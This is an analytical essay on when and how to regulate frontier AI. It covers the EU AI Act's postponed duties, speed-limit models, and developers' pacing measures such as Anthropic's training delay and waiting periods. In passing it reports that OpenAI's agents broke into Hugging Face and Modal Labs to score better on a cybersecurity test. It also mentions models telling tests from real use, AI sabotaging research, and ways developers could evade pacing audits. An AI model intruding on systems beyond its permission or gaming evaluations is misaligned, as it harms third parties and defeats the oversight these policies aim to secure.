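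Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. They accept that this gives more power to unelected officials. Companies also lose some certainty. The cost limit in SB 1047 was probably there to reassure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them.

Obsolete laws are hard to remove. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistaken AI law might stay in force for decades. This supports waiting, but it also weakens the option argument, because a legislature that rarely acts may be unable to act when it needs to, which makes the option to regulate later less valuable. Rinehart does not account for this.

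### When the evidence comes late

David Collingridge described the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know what harm a technology does, other products, jobs and habits have come to depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

In the purchase rule b ≥ (r + c)·I, r is the interest rate and c is the yearly rate at which the price I falls, so a falling price gives the buyer a reason to wait. In Collingridge's dilemma, the cost of controlling a technology rises over time instead. If it rises by 10 per cent a year and interest is 4 per cent, r + c is −6 per cent, so a government with a worthwhile regulation saves nothing by delaying it. Only the chance of learning that the regulation is mistaken can then justify the delay. The cost of some regulations may fall, however, because better AI makes testing and documentation cheaper.

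Collingridge recommended technologies and policies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. He did not conclude that governments should always regulate early, and his position is close to that of people who want to keep options open.

The International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, from February 2026, reports that AI's abilities are growing quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report also notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less informative.

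Governments partly determine how much evidence about AI risks becomes available. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) agrees that good policy needs evidence but warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before and are simple to measure, and companies choose what to reveal about their own systems. The paper also notes that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It concludes that AI regulation should first help people find and study the risks, for example by making developers document their systems and report incidents.

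Waiting has little value if no information arrives, which is a strong reply to the option argument. Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection may require a law. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

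### Whether time or use reveals the harm

How fast society should adopt a risky technology depends partly on whether time or use reveals its harms.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time. In the model, adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If a disaster would do a lot of damage, and more damage the more productive the technology is, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

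Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about AI's harms only by using it, so delay teaches them nothing. The case for adopting AI quickly is stronger if society can withdraw it afterwards.

Suppose an AI technology would bring a country $10 billion a year if it is safe and do $30 billion of harm a year if it is not. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is safe, and the country can never withdraw what it has adopted. Once people know the truth, they adopt all of it if it is safe and no more of it if it is harmful. The table shows the average gain over ten years in billions of dollars, ignoring interest. In the first column of figures, everyone learns the truth after a year, and in the second, only after a tenth of the technology has been in use for a year.

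| First year's policy | Time reveals the harm | Use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Adopt a tenth | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Adopt nothing | 72.0 | 59.4 |

The country should wait if the harm will become clear over time whether or not it uses the technology. If the harm can be discovered only through use, waiting a year just postpones the trial and costs $7.4 billion. In both cases, if the country could withdraw the technology after the first year, it would do best to adopt it fully at once, for an average gain of $74 billion.

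*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, who doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. The firm accepts more risk than society would because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

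The regulator can tax the firm, subsidise it or forbid it to exceed a certain scale. The policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale at each date and changes with the regulator's own evidence. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology, and the firm pays nothing while it stays below the cap.

In the second column of the table, the first-year cap would be a tenth. A firm that kept all of the gain and bore only a tenth of the harm would prefer to adopt everything, which is worth $74 billion to it, compared with $72.2 billion for starting with a tenth. The cap prevents that choice, which would leave society with $20 billion instead of $66.8 billion. If the firm's private tests showed in advance that the technology was harmful, it would not release even the permitted tenth, because it would lose money.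 With such tests, society's average gain would rise to $72.8 billion. A firm this willing to take risks holds back only when society would want it to, so the regulator need not intervene below the cap.

A tax on development can fail where a hard limit works. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe a firm that faces a steady tax on development and grows slightly more optimistic as long as no disaster happens. The firm pays the tax and continues, although society, with the same information, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that the resulting loss, which a hard limit prevents, can be arbitrarily large.

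Both papers study a single firm, so they do not cover a foreign rival that the cap does not bind. A regulator would also need a reliable measure of scale, which is hard to write into law, as the increasingly outdated limits in American bills show. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they judged that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, but OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems the following month.

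### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union legislated early and then postponed part of its law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years after the European Commission proposed it. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk AI. This category includes uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants and judging whether people can repay a loan. It also includes AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, which Annex I covers. Companies that supply high-risk systems must, among other things, reduce the risks, check their data, keep logs and allow a person to intervene.

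The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, known as a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it has met the matching duty. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

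In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on the standards. After the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, the duties would begin six months later for Annex III systems, and no later than December 2027. For Annex I systems they would begin twelve months later, and no later than August 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept only the final dates so that companies would have a fixed day to plan for.

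Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over Annex I delayed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records Parliament's approval on 16 June, the Council's on 29 June and the final act on 8 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the act was published on 24 July. The change took effect three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

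| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A supervised test environment for AI in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
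| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponement did not affect the most capable models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of these models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and that the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement power on schedule.

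Parliament and the Council justify the delay by pointing to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Without those standards and authorities, companies faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. Both institutions say the changes do not reduce protection, but that is hard to reconcile with a 16-month gap in which the duties for high-risk uses do not apply.

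Critics object for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only gained time without fixing this. Civil society groups want more enforcement, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November they were urging EU leaders to support it in full.

Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much harm the duties would have prevented. Suppose 1,000 companies would each have spent an extra €150,000 to comply without standards. Postponing the duties by 16 months saves them €150 million, so the delay is worthwhile if the duties would have prevented less than about €9.4 million of harm a month. Most of that harm falls on job applicants and borrowers rather than on the companies that save money.

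Some of that harm may continue after the wait ends. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that installs a hiring system in mid-2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the requirements.

So far there is little sign that waiting has improved the standards. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, was officially recognised in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management (how a company organises its work) and arrived 18 months after the first deadline. The other standards are still in development. The drafters had started years before the postponement, which took effect only three months before the standard came out, so the postponement probably changed the standard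 very little. It did spare companies from having to comply before the standard existed.

Outsiders will struggle to judge whether the drafters are using the extra time well. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a 27 November request for more openness about how the standards are made.

The American television regulator used its delay to run a contest between prototypes, which produced the information it was waiting for. The closest European equivalent is the regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus gave member states another year to open these sandboxes, so it also postponed a source of evidence.

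The delay may also encourage further delay. Companies help write the standards, and those that expect high compliance costs benefit if late standards postpone their legal duties. Parliament and the Council reduced this incentive by choosing fixed dates over the Commission's flexible ones, but the original dates were also fixed and were still postponed.

### Paying now for the ability to act later

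Some advocates want governments to postpone detailed rules but start preparing for them now. Winter and Bullock call this radical optionality. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that nobody can yet say what rules it will need. Governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways to test models and share information, so those that start only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond in a measured way.

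Most of the proposed measures give governments information or skills. Developers would report to a government office on the risks of their models, auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. Agencies would test models, help developers protect model weights, and hire more experts than they currently need. Winter and Bullock also opposed a 2025 plan to bar American states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The plan would have removed the states' option to regulate when Congress had not yet used its own option to do so. The Senate rejected it by 99 to 1.

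Preparation may also prevent bad laws, because a government that faces a crisis unprepared is likely to choose a crude response. IFP gives the example of a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also stop people from using the new computing power to solve other problems.

Winter and Bullock say the costs to companies would be negligible. They write that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing the email's contents, although developers already do much of it for their own purposes.

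They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the money. This argument is too broad, because it would support any number of competing programmes at once. Governments and developers already struggle to hire the few people who can evaluate frontier models, and more money does not immediately produce more of them.

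IFP's 2026 report responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of this research, but much less evidence about how dangerous that would be. It therefore proposes 23 measures that would have few downsides or bring other benefits if the danger turns out to be small.

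One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184. By comparison, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when it gained the power to demand access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If You's estimate is right, Anthropic spends $84 million on computing and infrastructure in less than a day.

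The full programme would cost much more. IFP also wants a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, research on how to check that other countries keep their agreements, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and epidemics. Some of its proposals go beyond preparation. Tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, for instance, would reduce manufacturers' sales as soon as they took effect.

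Whether the capacity is worth its cost depends on how likely the government is to use it. Suppose CAISI costs $420 million over five years and would let the government avoid $10 billion of a $100 billion loss. The expected benefit is $10 billion multiplied by the chance that the need arises and by the chance that the government then acts. This covers the cost if the product of the two chances is at least 4.2 per cent. If the chance of need is one in ten, the government would have to be at least 42 per cent likely to act.

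### Whether a government would use its option

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that governments may use such powers too readily, and they answer it with supervision by elected politicians. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because governments can misuse them. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government was abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish an American company.

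A government may also fail to act when it should. IFP wants CAISI to set risk thresholds in advance, but crossing one would only make the government consider moving resources from automated AI research to safety and other uses. IFP writes that nobody has to follow the guidelines exactly, and sees their main value in the planning. Officials could therefore have the staff, data and a clear warning, and still decide to do nothing.

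A regulator may want to change its policy after announcing it. A firm might slow down or speed up to influence the next rule, or the regulator might rule out a danger that had justified the policy. The second result in *Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo, shows that among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

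Their regulator keeps the same aims throughout, but a real government may lose an election to a party with different aims. The reporting rule that Winter and Bullock praise came from the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the US government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties but took up its powers over general-purpose models on the planned date. Uuk reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Asking questions is easy for a regulator, so this is only weak evidence that the Commission would restrict a model.

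A government is more likely to act if action is the default. Suppose three institutions each independently have an 80 per cent chance of favouring a safeguard. If all three must approve it, the chance that it takes effect is 51 per cent. If it takes effect unless all three agree to stop it, the chance is over 99 per cent. Real institutions are less independent, because the same lobbyists and news reach all of them. Europe's duties for high-risk AI were due to start automatically, but the Commission, Parliament and the Council all agreed to postpone them.

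## Agreed delays and waiting periods at frontier developers

Frontier developers can slow down, alone or together, while governments decide whether to use their powers. In an agreed delay, each developer gives up sales and progress, and everyone gets more time to prepare for a dangerous capability.

How long a delay postpones a capability depends on who takes part, because the capability arrives when the first developer reaches it. Suppose three developers would reach it in months 12, 14 and 15. If the leader alone waits six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks later. If the leader alone waits six months, the second developer reaches it in month 14, so it arrives only two months later and the leader falls four months behind. If all three wait six months, it arrives six months later and they keep their order.

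### From an open letter to a six-week delay

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had also entered at least one other company, Modal Labs, to try to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. Altman later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

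A week after the disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories, who included Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

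On the first evening they made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The shares are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

In September, Amodei called for AI progress itself to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Amodei also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

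Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic committed to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a developer keeps a promise to slow down but does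 not itself slow development.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. None of the four layers requires a developer to slow down, although the outside auditors could later help verify a delay.

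In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a wider power to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

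Anthropic also announced several steps of its own:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
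- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.
- It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Four ways to slow down

Many supporters of pacing have not said how it would work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means and that many possible mechanisms are flawed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the days after the July letter, compares four measures that the US government could impose.

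| Instrument | What it delays | What auditors must observe | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Every improvement to frontier models, including internal ones | Whether all computing power serves outside customers | Generate training data early and use it after the pause |
| Compute floors, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | Capability research, which has little computing power left | How the developer uses its chips, and whether it publishes the safety work | Have another company generate training data and buy it back |
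| Limit on models used for research, such as none trained in the past nine months | AI's help in building its successors | What the models do inside the company | Pass capability research off as safety work, if the rule exempts that |
| Risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe a month | Only the steps that assessors judge too dangerous | The whole development process | Press the assessors for low estimates |

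The forecasters would start with the pause because it needs the least preparation, then move to either the floors or the limit on models.

Under the compute floors, a developer would have to publish the results of its safety research and most of the code. If it used the computing power reserved for safety research on capability research instead, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals, so auditors would not need to decide which research counts as safety. But a developer may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which could make the research less relevant to its real systems.

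A limit on the models used for research slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid can therefore accept the limit without expecting to lose much. The limit would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

The forecasters considered the risk ceiling the best instrument in principle, because developers could advance whenever they had made it safe to do so. But the ceiling depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. A monthly ceiling also permits more total risk the longer it lasts. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent risk every month reach a combined risk of 42 per cent after 18 months and 60 per cent after 30.

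Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that all these rules except a complete shutdown of the chips need reliable accounts of computing power. Otherwise a developer could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. This applies to waiting periods too, even though their terms don't mention computing power.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes having independent auditors verify developers' accounts of how they use computing power, and then limiting the share that goes to capability research. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen accept that a developer determined to cheat could get around basic record-keeping, but think further checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a developer's total computing power, a developer capped at 15 per cent might use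 21 per cent for capability research unnoticed. One restricted to 5 per cent by the minimum shares set for other uses could more than double its capability research.

### How much time each measure buys

The day after Amodei announced Anthropic's measures, the AI Futures Project estimated their effect. The table combines Lifland's (2026) figures from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* with Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a compute cap.

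| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
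| At most 15% of computing power for capability research from January 2027 | Very rapid progress driven by AI research | About a year |

The pretraining delay has a small effect because the company's research continues. Its staff can run experiments, keep improving existing models and look for better training methods. They can also use the computing power freed by postponing the run.

Better methods then make up for some of the delay. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a run delayed by six weeks needs about 19 per cent less computing. A 13-week run would take 10.6 weeks and finish about three and a half weeks late instead of six. Later models lose less time, because they depend more on accumulated research than on when this run began.

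*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports this explanation with a model in which better methods come from computing power spent on experiments. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. Postponing one training run would do little to slow progress in such a model if total research computing stayed the same. The model excludes the possibility of AI driving rapid progress through better software alone.

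At first, a waiting period barely slows research, because a two-week-old model is almost as useful as the newest one. Once AI does most of the research and improves quickly, the wait before using each generation delays the building of the next, and these delays add up. This probably explains why the 14-day wait postpones the later milestone by about twice its own length.

The six-week delay may still be worthwhile for reasons these estimates don't measure. It is mainly meant to protect the next model's weights and improve the model's alignment. If Anthropic finishes a security upgrade before training starts, the upgrade will protect the new weights from the start. But six weeks is only long enough to change software and working practices. The buildings and hardware needed for RAND's highest security level take years.

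The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for a 60-to-90-day wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so a developer might avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. The forecasters also disagree about when AI will fully automate software engineering, with medians from 2027 to 2030. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the estimated number of days, because it depends on whether research continues under each measure.

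In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) suggest combining a cap with a waiting period. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have more effect later.

### Whether China would catch up

The most common objection to an agreed delay is that Chinese developers would gain ground. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. In the three-developer example, extending a delay beyond the leader's margin gained no additional time. Likewise, a national delay that China ignores would gain no more time than the American lead over China.

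The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so an American slowdown would slow them too. If Chinese developers depend less on American work than the forecasters think, China would catch up in closer to four to eight months.

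American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by the most capable states, so a faster American advance may give China a better model to steal. A slower advance could lengthen the American lead if developers used the time to improve security.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once. The advantage could shrink if China pooled its computing power and American companies didn't, or if export controls failed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that chips also offer a way to enforce an international agreement, since frontier AI depends on a very specific supply chain.

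### Incumbents, and computing power saved for later

A joint slowdown may also protect the companies that are already ahead. They could earn money from their existing models for longer, with less risk that a rival overtakes them. Customers would wait longer for better models. Critics have accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to suit itself.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise is consistent with this suspicion, but investors may instead have welcomed a lower risk of an accident. Unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have moved the price.

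A rule's effect on competition depends largely on its design. If it covers only frontier developers, smaller companies can catch up. If it limits every frontier developer to the same share of computing power, a government has less room to favour one of them than it would under a risk ceiling. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than any federal one. A company seeking protection from regulation would be unlikely to support that.

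Developers can also accumulate computing power during a delay and use it all at once afterwards. In Gan's model, the growth of computing power during a pause is an advantage because the developer can put more of it into safety research. This growth becomes dangerous if a government lifts the restriction suddenly and developers put all their computing power into capabilities.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid progress would follow a restriction only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if progress can then largely return to where it would have been. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that rise gradually, and warns that a pause that ends before the critical period may add no time to it. The AI Futures Project worries most about long international agreements, because they would leave the most unused computing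 power if they collapsed. A 14-day wait creates very little potential for rapid progress afterward, since ending it gives researchers a model only two weeks newer.

### Whether the time goes to safety

A delay without any safety work mostly postpones the danger. Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people to safety work is therefore an important part of its announcement, although they make up only about 2 per cent of the staff listed on LinkedIn in July. They include senior leaders from the teams that build its models, so moving them may also slow capability research.

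Outsiders cannot easily tell a real delay from a convenient one. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The evaluators inside Anthropic are better placed to check. Anthropic could also repeat its July estimate, which put safety work at about 6 per cent of research computing, and publish the figure for December.

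An agreement between companies needs stronger evidence, because each company has to know that the others are keeping to it. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that pacing must be collective and verifiable.

### Too weak or too costly

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but considers Anthropic's measures far too weak. He expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as competition with China allowed.

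In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of raising the field's standards by leading it. He argues that a company that does this is still racing and draws its rivals into the race. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

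The Trump administration prefers to let companies continue development and regulate themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Leicht expects some form of pacing but considers a full pause a blunder, because developers might have to resume from a worse position. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because people would lose benefits such as new cures. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

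That loss can be large even when a delay is short. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day. Each day of delay would then mean 17,000 more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, a day's delay would save more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about two in a million. Someone who accepts these figures and still opposes any slowing must believe that an extra day of safety work would reduce the risk by less than that, or that a rival would use the day to build advanced AI first.
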